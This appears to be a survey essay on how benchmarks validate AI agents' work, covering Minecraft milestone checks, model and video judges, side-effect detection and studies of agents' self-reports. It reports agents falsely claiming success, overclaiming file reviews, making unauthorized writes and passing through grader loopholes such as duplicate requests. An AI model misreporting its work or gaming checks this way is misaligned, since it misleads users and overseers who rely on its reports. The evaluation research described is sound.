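The program therefore gives the same verdict every time it reads the same state, but that verdict can be wrong when the template doesn't fit the task well. For example, the milestone for killing a zombie requires that no zombies remain in a large box, so the agent would also pass if the zombie escaped or died by accident. In their prompt, Ju and colleagues ask for a very generous box so that the creature stays inside it.

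The template for finding things is looser. By default, the agent must be within 16 blocks of the target, measured horizontally, and facing within 60 degrees of it on either side. An agent in range that faces a random direction therefore passes one time in three, and one that turns in a full circle is bound to pass at some point. The rule doesn't check height or whether a wall blocks the view. Since the scenes extend only about 20 blocks from the starting point, some targets will be in range before the agent moves.

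Two other recommendations in the prompt are too weak. For tasks such as holding a sword, the milestone only requires the sword to be in the inventory, although the evaluator can read what is in the agent's hand. For eating, the prompt also recommends the inventory template, with a note to check that the count changed. But the template only tests for a minimum number of items, so it can't detect that a loaf of bread is gone.

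Ju and colleagues had human annotators review the generated tests by watching Claude Opus 4.6 attempt every task. The annotators rejected a task if its steps were in the wrong order, if they rated the scene below 4 out of 5, or if any milestone failed to match its step. Of 1,039 tasks, 813 passed. The pass rate fell from 89 percent for one-step tasks to 66 percent for four-step tasks, roughly as expected if each step had a separate 10 percent chance of a defect. When a single model worked alone, only 44 percent of its tasks passed.

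This is the most thorough human check of coded tests among these studies, though the annotators saw only Claude Opus 4.6's attempt at each task. They could notice a milestone that misjudged that attempt, but they could easily have missed a loophole the model never used.

Annotators also rated the agent's performance from 1 to 5. The average rating was close to 4 when the program marked every milestone as complete, and below 3 when it marked none. Ju and colleagues conclude that the milestones are a reliable proxy for human judgment. The averages differ in the expected direction, but they can hide many individual errors. The annotators had also compared the program's verdict on each milestone with their own, and a count of the disagreements would have been more informative.

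Counting milestones captures partial progress that a single final verdict misses. On tasks with two or more steps, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 55 percent of the milestones but completed only 24 percent of the tasks. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached slightly more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43 percent against 42) but completed fewer tasks (18 percent against 21).

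### A critic that reads the inventory

An agent that sets its own goals needs a grader for tasks nobody foresaw. Voyager, the 2023 agent built on Mineflayer, used GPT-4 as a *critic*, a model that reads the agent's state after an attempt and decides whether the task is complete. In *ODYSSEY*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built their agent on Voyager's environment and published their critic's instructions.

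The critic receives the task, nearby blocks and creatures, equipment, chest information, the inventory before and after the attempt, and a log of messages from the run. It returns its reasoning, a verdict and, after a failure, advice. The agent uses the result to plan its next move, so a wrong verdict can make it repeat finished work or start a step it isn't ready for.

Liu and colleagues let the critic use the log as evidence of failure but never of success. This is sensible, because a message such as "No hoe in inventory. Craft a hoe first!" is a good reason to think that the agent didn't till the field. A message reporting success at the end of the run shows only that the program reached the line that prints it. The same rule would have helped with the carrot, but Mohan Doss and colleagues don't describe one like it for their evaluator.

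The critic's other rules are looser. For a crafting task, it should pass the agent if the item is in the current inventory or equipment. An agent that already has a crafting table can therefore pass without doing anything, even though the critic also receives the earlier inventory. For a mining task, the item must either be in the inventory or have increased in number, but the second condition is redundant because any item that meets it also meets the first. For a tilling task, the agent passes if there is any farmland nearby.

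All three rules fail the do-nothing check from the previous section. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by instructing the planning model not to repeat tasks or collect items the agent already has, but this works only as long as the model follows those instructions.

They also limit the tasks to suit the grader. When the agent explores freely, its planner must avoid tasks that the player's status can't confirm, such as placing four torches or digging a hole. The instructions rule out placing, building and trading altogether. This prevents many wrong verdicts, but it also means that the agent's success rate doesn't measure its ability to build. The restriction may have been unnecessary, because Liu and colleagues' own library has functions that check which blocks are at or near given coordinates, and a coded test could have used them to look for the torches.

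### Judging from video

Zheng and colleagues built MCU, a benchmark of 3,452 basic tasks that Ju and colleagues later drew on for MineExplorer. For tasks such as decorating a cave, MCU uses GPT-4o instead of coded tests to grade a video of the run. GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then examines one video frame in every 30 and gives a score from 0 to 1 under each heading.

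Zheng and colleagues report 91.5 percent agreement with human ratings. Expert players watched pairs of videos of the same task and voted for the better one, and the model picked a winner by comparing the scores it had given the two videos. The 91.5 percent is an average F1 score, which combines the share of a method's picks that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

The 91.5 covers only the 236 pairs left after Zheng and colleagues removed those that players had voted a tie or said were both bad. The remaining pairs were presumably easier to judge. The figure is also an average over all six headings, including 100 for creativity. The score for task progress, the heading closest to what a validator checks, is 84. Choosing the better of two attempts also differs from deciding whether either one succeeded, since one failed attempt can be better than another.

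GPT-4o's scores varied by type of task, from 100 for survival and exploration to 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting. Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak crafting result to small details the model has to notice. An inventory count is most useful for mining and crafting. A new furnace can be hard to spot in a menu that is open for a second or two, but a snapshot records it as one more furnace. Code is less suited to grading building, since a person can recognize a decent house that would take pages of code to define.

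In a separate test, human experts and the model scored single videos. Their scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell exactly together. Two humans who scored the same video had a correlation of 0.83, so the model was nearly as consistent with people as they were with each other. Zheng and colleagues also tested MineCLIP, a model from the MineDojo project that scores how well a video matches a description. It averaged 35 on the video pairs, while GPT-4o averaged 84.

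The BASALT competition used people to grade its agents. Its four tasks are easy to describe but hard to specify in code: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of farm animals next to a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village. Code could count the animals in the pen, but whether a house matches the village's style is a matter of judgment. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent photographs the waterfall by ending the run, and its final view serves as the picture.

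Milani and colleagues collected 3,049 comparisons of agents from the 2022 competition. For each one, a judge watched videos of two agents doing the same task, chose the better one, and explained the choice in writing. The judge also answered other questions, such as which player seemed more human. The work took 65 paid judges 273 hours, or more than five minutes per comparison. The researchers discarded answers from careless judges, including those who gave the same answer every time.

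A rating system called TrueSkill then turned the choices into a score for each agent, much as a chess rating summarizes wins and losses. The two human experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best program 0.73, and an agent that acted at random −1.35. The scores give a clear ranking, but they don't show how often the best program built an acceptable house, because a judge who sees two ruined villages still has to pick one or call a draw.

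Milani and colleagues recommend automatic grading for quick feedback during development but require human judges for the final result. But they used a much weaker test for their other dataset, nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the same tasks. They counted a video as a success if the player ended it deliberately, without dying or running out of time. By that measure 95 percent succeeded, but the figure is based on self-reports, since the players themselves decided that they had finished.

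The table compares the graders. For MineNPC-Task, the third column gives the most likely reading of the paper.

| Study | What the grader reads | Who decides | Checked against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineNPC-Task (Mohan Doss and colleagues) | Snapshots before and after, recent chat, perhaps a camera image | Probably a language model | No comparison reported |
| MineCollab (White and colleagues) | Food and crafted items, or the building and its blueprint | Code | No comparison reported |
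| MineExplorer (Ju and colleagues) | Inventory, position, blocks and creatures after every turn | Code that language models configured | Yes: people screened every task and rated runs by one model |
| Odyssey (Liu and colleagues) | Inventory before and after, nearby blocks, equipment, run log | Language model | No comparison reported |
| MCU (Zheng and colleagues) | One video frame in 30 | Vision model | Yes: F1 of 84 for task progress, 91.5 on average over six headings |
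| BASALT (Milani and colleagues) | Pairs of videos | People | People are the graders |

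## Can a validator catch changes that nobody asked for?

Suppose the player who wants 20 oak logs lives in a cabin made of oak logs, and the cabin is closer than the nearest tree. The agent takes down the front wall, puts 20 logs in its inventory and stops. The result passes all four wordings of the criterion from the earlier table, because every condition is about the logs and none covers the state of the cabin.

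Adding "and the cabin is intact" to the validator fixes only this case. The agent could also have emptied a chest, trampled the wheat or let the cows out, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might damage.

### Stating what must stay the same

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a similar difficulty in 1969, now known as the *frame problem*. If a logical description of painting a door includes only the fact that the door becomes red, we can't infer that the door is still where it was or that the window is still closed. Someone has to state those facts too, and a world with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need close to 100,000 such statements. STRIPS, the early robot planner, avoids them with the convention that anything not on an action's two lists stays as it was.

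A validator can't adopt that convention, because it has to check whether the agent changed anything else. But the delta already contains every change to the recorded state, so the validator's author can write a short list of permitted changes and have the validator reject all others.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply this rule to 224 office tasks on copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Their validator copies every database table before and after the run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and updated records. In one Box task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the properly filed one. The task's two assertions expect one particular deletion and one particular update. A separate list names fields to ignore, such as the time of the last edit. In symbols:

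pass = 1 if every assertion holds and (delta − permitted changes) is empty, and 0 otherwise.

Partial credit follows the same rule. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but also deletes an unrelated record scores 0, not 8 out of 10.

τ-bench, which requires the final database to match a stored correct one, gets similar protection without a list. Pysklo and colleagues write that it doesn't check unrelated records, but a comparison of the complete database would show changes to those as well. The drawback of a stored result is that it accepts only one outcome, while a list can leave some details open.

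Neither method catches changes outside the snapshot, so the validator in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reads user roles, access permissions and settings along with the data. An agent that leaves every row intact but gives itself administrator rights has made a serious change. In Minecraft, a snapshot of blocks and inventories would not show a change to the game rules.

### A duplicate payment request

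A list of permitted changes can also define a change too loosely. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request. They then use each new request's recipient to match it to an expected share.

The correct solution sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last request, so one coworker received two. The run still passed because the tests allowed new requests and matched them by recipient, which merged the duplicate with the original.

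Abrich repeated the final write in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repetition caused no further change to the data that Abrich could count. The tests caught it in three of the other five and missed it in two, the work dinner and a task that adds songs to a queue. Adding one assertion about the number of new records let the tests catch the repetition in both of those templates without rejecting any correct runs. A validator should therefore define the permitted change as "one new request to each of these three people" rather than "new payment requests."

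Agents sometimes repeat a payment request unprompted. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, this happened in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request. All 29 failed, so none was wrongly passed.

Deciding which changes to permit is harder. In one of Abrich's archived runs, the agent added the right songs and then started the music. The tests passed the run, and some users would have welcomed the extra step.

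*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make changes that nobody asked for. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, each with a set of authorized writes. Any other successful write counts as collateral damage. The grader takes the writes from the agent's tool calls instead of a delta between snapshots, so it also catches damage that the agent later undoes. Across 11 models, 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized write.

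That figure includes ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so there is no goal to miss and every run counts as a success. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate is 4.1 percent, which is a better estimate of how often a run that achieves a real goal also has a side effect.

Three outside annotators also judged a sample of the writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they were split on others. For example, an assistant answering a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the linked internal ticket. SABENCH counts that comment as overreach, though some managers would expect it.

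### Failing without doing damage

Suppose two agents are sent to collect wood and both fail. One finds no trees and returns with nothing. The other runs out of time with half of the player's cabin wall in its inventory. A validator that returns only pass or fail gives both the same result, even though the second agent has left the player with a wall to rebuild.

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 28 Windows workflows, many of them in older medical and accounting programs that people have to operate by mouse and keyboard. Each run starts in a fresh virtual machine. The validator compares files, database rows or other application state from before and after the run, and accepts only the intended changes. For a failed run, it applies a different condition, usually that the monitored state is unchanged.

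Combining the agent's report with the validator's finding gives four outcomes. In a *valid success*, the agent reports completion and has reached the goal, while in an *invalid success* it reports completion but leaves something wrong. In a *valid failure*, the agent stops without causing harm, and in an *invalid failure* it stops after causing some. Reintjes and colleagues call the share of valid outcomes *atomicity*, after the database rule that a transaction should happen completely or not at all. These are the results with expert-written instructions, converted from percentages to counts.

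| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 had perfect atomicity because it almost never finished anything. A program that did nothing would get the same score, so atomicity is only useful alongside the number of valid successes. Each agent tried each workflow once, so a difference of one or two runs means little.

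When the researchers replaced the experts' instructions with ones that a model had written from screen recordings, Claude Opus 4.6's valid successes fell from 22 to 14 and its valid failures rose from 3 to 11. Its total of acceptable outcomes stayed at 25, so with worse instructions it stopped more often but did no more damage.

Reintjes and colleagues call all invalid outcomes unsafe side effects, which is too broad. An agent that looks up a patient and returns the wrong record number counts as an invalid success even if it changed nothing. In other cases, the agent puts a wrong value in the right place. One agent added a new patient to a dental practice's database and reported success, but the stored insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A list that permits "one new patient row" would have allowed this error, so the list has to specify values as well as the number of rows.

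### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 attempts each

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026, applies the same principle on a larger scale. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but its special requests field is still empty, as the guest discovers at check-in.

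*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 507 tasks, which cover five fictional organizations: a retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. A small language model plays the customer or employee and reveals further facts only when the agent asks for them. The agent has a policy manual of up to 3,700 words and tools that read or change the company's records. Each attempt gets its own copy of the starting database.

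After the conversation, a *side-effect extractor* collects what changed:

e = Δ(s0, sT, ρ),

where ρ is the transcript. The task's checks, c1 to cm, each return 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product:

V = c1(sT, e, ρ) × c2(sT, e, ρ) × ... × cm(sT, e, ρ).

Every check has to pass, because a single 0 makes the product 0. The main check compares the *hashes* of the final and expected databases. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and it changes if the data change. If the hashes don't match, the software reports which fields or records are wrong, missing or extra. This is practical because the databases have only 72 to 231 rows.

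The validator grades 477 tasks on the state alone, so an agent can make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the customer and still pass. For the other 30, a model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. In the quiet-room task, for example, the agent must tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. Li and colleagues left out any workflow with more than one defensible result, because each task has only one expected database.

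They ran 18 models 20 times on every task and calculated several measures. If a model passes a task C times out of 20, then:

- *pass@1* is the average of C/20 over all tasks, the chance that a single attempt succeeds;
- *pass^20* is the average of (C/20)²⁰, an estimate of the chance that 20 attempts in a row all succeed.

A task that a model passes 19 times out of 20 adds 0.95 to the first average but only 0.36 to the second.

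| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 of 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

The counts are safer to compare than the pass^20 column, because Claude Opus 5's 47.53 percent is exactly its share of tasks with 20 passes (241 of 507), while the other models' figures also include credit for near misses.

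Claude Opus 5 passes 66.50 percent of attempts on average but only 47.53 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues present this fall as a lack of reliability, though it could have been larger. If the model had a 66.5 percent chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about 0.03 percent of tasks. It always passed 241 tasks and never passed 106, so its result was the same every time on more than two-thirds of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same average but gave mixed results on 334 tasks. A company could keep Claude Opus 5 away from the kinds of request it always gets wrong, but would find it much harder to know which requests to keep from GPT-5.4.

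Kimi-K3 passed 476 of the tasks at least once, so few of them can be impossible. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, which words its replies differently each time and occasionally invents facts. In a sample of its follow-up messages, two judge models flagged 6.3 percent for invented facts, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked.

### How the Thinkingbox runs failed

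Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models and found that most looked finished. In 81 percent, the agent had called a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation normally, with its completion marker and no open question. In 67 percent, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. A grader that looked only for these signs would have passed those runs. The database comparison found at least one wrong value in 78 percent of the failures, something missing in 25 percent and something extra in 43 percent, with some failures in more than one category. The 12 models failed about two-thirds of their runs, so the figures mostly describe agents weaker than Claude Opus 5.

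The software assigns each failed run the first category that fits, in a fixed order that starts with tool errors. On average across 14 models, 79.9 percent of failures involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Another 10.3 percent were wrong updates, 7.0 percent were incomplete replies to the user, and 2.9 percent lacked a required change. A run with both a tool error and a wrong update counts only as a tool error, so the other categories look rarer than they are.

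One of the wrong updates came from a run where every tool call worked. A customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay $210. The policy allowed her two payment arrangements a year, and the agent had just read that she'd already had two. It granted a third and closed the ticket.

A request doesn't always cover every change the agent is expected to make. In another case, a simulated shopper asked about the status of a ticket for a missing package. The agent found the ticket and reported its status correctly, and the shopper replied that this solved the problem. But the run failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold during the carrier's investigation, even though nobody in the conversation had asked for that. Whoever writes a validator therefore has to take permitted and required changes from the workplace's rules as well as from the request.

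### A world that changes by itself

Microsoft says a benchmark must control the starting point and "every way the state can change" to catch changes nobody asked for. Any difference in the final database then comes from the agent. A Minecraft world fails this condition within seconds, because wheat grows, cows wander, monsters appear at night and other players build. A validator that rejected every change not on its list would fail every agent.

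The author can still write a list, but it has to have different rules for different parts of the world. Here is one for the task "collect 20 oak logs," where the agent starts near the player's cabin with an axe and some food.

| Part of the state | Permitted changes | Response to any other change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's inventory | 20 to 26 more oak logs; any saplings, sticks or apples; a worn axe; less food | Fail |
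| Cabin and fences | None, unless the player made them | Fail if the agent made it; otherwise review |
| Chests and player's inventory | Anything the player did | Fail if the agent did it; otherwise review |
| Nearby oak trees | Logs and leaves disappear; saplings appear | Review |
| Wheat field | Plants grow; the player harvests | Review |
| Cows in the pen | They move about inside it; calves are born | Review |
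| Wild animals, monsters, weather, time | Anything | Ignore |

The upper limit of 26 logs lets the agent finish its last tree but not clear the forest. The duplicate payment request shows why a validator needs such a limit.

The second row needs information that the game doesn't store. A log that grew in a tree and a log that somebody placed in a wall are the same type of block, so the author has to mark the cabin's coordinates before the run or ask the player where it is. Several rows also depend on who made a change, which a delta doesn't show. An event log on the server can record which player broke a block or opened a chest, so that the validator doesn't attribute the change to the agent when the player removes a wall to add a window.

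A validator can return a third verdict, "review", for changes it can't explain. If a cow is missing, a person may have to check whether the agent killed it. A rule strict enough to catch all real damage of this kind would also fail many agents that did nothing wrong. The validator's author can reserve automatic failure for changes to things that rarely change by themselves, such as a cabin wall.

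An event log will still miss damage that the agent causes indirectly. If the agent leaves the gate open and the cows walk out, the log records only that the agent opened the gate. If a creeper follows the agent home and explodes beside the cabin, the log lists the creeper as the cause.

### A run without the agent

To catch indirect damage, the researcher can copy the saved world and run it for the same length of time without the agent. If the cows stay in the pen in this *control run* but escape when the agent is present, the agent is the likely cause.

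A single control run isn't enough, because much of what happens in Minecraft is random. If a villager dies in 6 of 20 control runs, one death in the agent's run is weak evidence against it. But if the villager dies in 15 of 20 agent runs, the agent is probably doing something dangerous, such as leading monsters into the village. This comparison estimates how often the agent causes damage, but it can't establish whether the agent caused the death in a particular run. A hole in a cabin wall after a single agent run is much stronger evidence if the wall never lost a block in 20 control runs.

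The control also needs someone in the world to keep the chunks loaded, or the wheat might not grow at all. An idle bot at the starting point helps, but it doesn't reproduce all the effects of the agent's presence. An agent that walks 100 blocks to a forest loads different chunks and attracts different monsters just by being there.

A similar difficulty arises in *SafeLife*, a test environment that Wainwright and Eckersley built to score AI agents on side effects as well as on their task (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019). It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that no cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so an agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming near it.

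The effects can also continue long after the agent stops. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife therefore averages the state over a series of steps after the run ends. A Minecraft validator could do the same by counting the cows in the pen every few seconds for two minutes, in both the agent's run and the controls. A cow briefly standing in the gateway would then hardly affect the score, but an empty pen would.

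Control runs work for a benchmark with a saved world and no human participants. When a live player takes part, nobody can replay the session without the agent to see what the player would have done, so the validator has only the list of permitted changes, the event log and the player's own account.

Researchers can also reduce the changes that happen without the agent. Minecraft's game rules can stop monsters from appearing, prevent creatures from damaging blocks and switch off the random updates that make crops grow. The delta then contains little besides the agent's work, so a strict list becomes practical again. But the same random updates make leaves disappear after someone cuts down a tree, so without them, leaves would stay floating where the agent had cut down trees. And without monsters, an agent that left the cabin door open at night would pass.

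## How often does an agent's report disagree with the world?

A researcher can compare a validator's verdict with the agent's own report and count how often they disagree. The agent may claim a success that the state contradicts, or reach the goal and never report it. Several groups measured these errors in 2026, mostly in customer-service, household and coding tasks rather than in Minecraft.

### False success in customer service

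The largest count is in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). It covers 9,876 published runs of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Under the benchmark's grading, 8,146 runs passed and 1,730 failed.

Advani searched the last message of each failed run for fixed phrases to find out what the agent had told the customer. "Successfully," "has been" and "you're all set" count as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counts as an admission of failure. A failed run is a false success if the message contains a claim and no admission, and an honest failure if it contains an admission and no claim. Messages with both or neither are ambiguous.

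| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | about 0.4% |

The three middle percentages are shares of failed runs. The last column is closer to what a customer would experience. Across the three domains, 616 runs were false successes, or about 6 percent of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 7 percent of all completion claims were false.

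GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 percent of its failures, the two Claude models in 30 to 35 percent, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tended to argue there that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. These shares don't show which model misleads customers most often, because that also depends on how often each model fails. A model that fails 5 percent of its runs and claims success in 80 percent of those makes a false claim in 4 percent of all runs, while one that fails 40 percent and claims success in 20 percent of those does so in 8 percent.

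A person who read 200 of the transcripts agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels, but the phrase search doesn't test whether a claim is true. For example, the ThinkingBox agent granted a customer a third payment arrangement when company policy allowed two. If it had told her that the arrangement "has been set up," it would have been right about the database, but this method would record a false success because the run failed. Some of the 616 are probably accurate reports of the wrong action. The count also relies on the benchmark's reference result being correct. If that result is wrong, the method can record a false success for an agent that did the job properly and said so.

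The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer holds the phone, can check whether it has service, and can object immediately to a false claim. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain of its kind and differs from the others in other ways. The phrase lists may also lower the figure, because they lean toward refunds, bookings and orders and miss false claims such as "your data should be working now." But even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be 21 percent, less than half the share in the other domains.

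AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, avoids the problem of wording because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani used published runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all now old models. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so Advani left them out. The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and the agents reported "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8 percent).

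In Advani's counts, these two designs wrote "success" in the status field 2,014 times, and 71 percent of those reports were false. They wrote "fail" 454 times, and the totals imply that all of those runs had failed.

### Judges that read only the transcript

Advani then tested whether a second model could spot the false successes by reading the τ²-Bench transcripts. Five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) read about 300 runs and gave, for each, a verdict on whether the task was complete and a confidence rating. Advani scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

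Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in every condition.

| What the judge received | AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.576 |
| Transcript without the closing message | 0.640 |
| Transcript and a checklist of five criteria | 0.576 |
| Only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results | 0.605 |
| Transcript and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.590 |
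| Transcript and the benchmark's task specification | 0.632 |

Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident language. The judges rated honest failures as much less complete than false successes, although both kinds of run had failed. But language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score by only 0.064. Sonnet scored only 0.632 even though the task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken. These judges apparently had trouble comparing what the agent had done with what it was supposed to do.

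A much simpler program did better. It counts the words and word pairs in the closing message, gives more weight to rare ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them go with false success. On tasks not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the version. If people reviewed the 10 percent of runs ranked most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes with the program's ranking and 13 percent with the best judge's. Half of the program's alarms would be false.

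The comparison favors the program, which had learned from thousands of runs that the benchmark had already graded, while the judges had no examples. The program also benefits from how the runs were labeled. Advani counted a run as a false success only if it contained a phrase of completion, but applied no such filter to true successes, so the phrases themselves are a clue. When Advani removed the 30 most useful terms, the score hardly changed. In that check, however, the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so the program could have learned which tasks agents tend to fail. When it trained on airline runs and graded retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7, not far above the best judge's.

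Advani's matching test on AppWorld shows less than its scores suggest, because every run in it had failed. The task was to separate failed runs marked "success" from those marked "fail." The best judge scored 0.54 and the program 0.95, but a judge that correctly rated every run a failure would score 0.5. The program's 0.95 means it could predict what the agent had written in the status field, which anyone can read directly.

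### Finishing without noticing

An agent asked for 20 oak logs might collect them and then keep chopping until its time runs out. A state validator passes that run, even though the agent never told the player that the logs were ready. MineCollab's software hides this error because it removes the agent from the game as soon as it succeeds.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VIGIL to measure how often an agent's report disagrees with the world. They ran 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with 125 episodes for each of eight kinds of task, from clicking on a named object to moving an obstacle out of the way. After each step, the agent sees only a picture from its own viewpoint, with no message about whether its action worked. It must end the episode by submitting a report with a status such as "success," "fail," "on" or "open." If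 it submits nothing within the limit of 5 to 40 steps, the episode ends without a report.

Each episode gets two scores:

W = 1 if the goal holds in the final state, and 0 otherwise.

B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent's last action was a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | W | B | Reached goals correctly reported | Most common reporting error, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
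| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% | False report, 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% | No report, 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85% | False report, 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% | False report, 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, so a benchmark that read only the state would rate them similarly. But in 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it submitted no report and mostly walked around instead. The problem also occurred on short tasks. When InternVL only had to click on a visible object and report, it clicked correctly in 79.2 percent of episodes but completed both steps in only 16.0 percent. Slowness doesn't explain the missing reports, because models that reported correctly did so within about two steps of reaching the goal.

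The gap between W and B is a poor measure of honesty. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, has a gap of only four points, yet it submitted a false report in more than two-thirds of all episodes. The gap is small because the model rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to leave unreported. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 65 to 88 percent of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal. B doesn't capture these false claims, because an agent that fails scores 0 whether it claims success or admits failure.

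A low B score can also come from the format of the report. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, scored 94.4 percent on W and 0 on B in the tasks that ask whether an object is on or off, or open or closed. It always answered "success" or "fail" instead of giving the object's state. The model failed to follow instructions, so its B score doesn't show whether it could recognize the object's state.

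Better information about failed actions helped some models but not others. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with added signals for out-of-reach objects and blocked paths. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.9 points on W and 13.0 on B, so it reported nearly all of its additional successes. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its B rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ended more episodes without a report. InternVL's share of episodes without a report stayed about the same.

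### Claims about work that leaves no trace

Reading a file doesn't change it, so two snapshots can't show whether an agent read it. Yet developers often ask an agent to review documents or code, then rely on its account of what it read. To check that account, a researcher needs the tool calls and their results.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five such jobs, including a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. All the files for a job fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool result contained a single line unique to that file. Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9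 percent).

A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of touched and untouched files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted that it hadn't covered everything. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, which make up 80.4 percent of incomplete runs, misleading.

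The ranking of models depends on whether a report that omits a gap counts as misleading. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10 percent of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but in 66 percent it didn't mention the gap. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap (25 runs) or falsely claimed a complete review (36 runs). A grader that looked only for false statements would rate Grok as far more honest, though Grok's reports on incomplete runs would usually mislead readers too.

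The researchers had also planted defects in the files to see how much harm a false claim could do. Agents missed 58 percent of the defects in runs with an explicit false claim, compared with 32 percent in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 77 percent, in runs where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reports at least knew that the review was incomplete.

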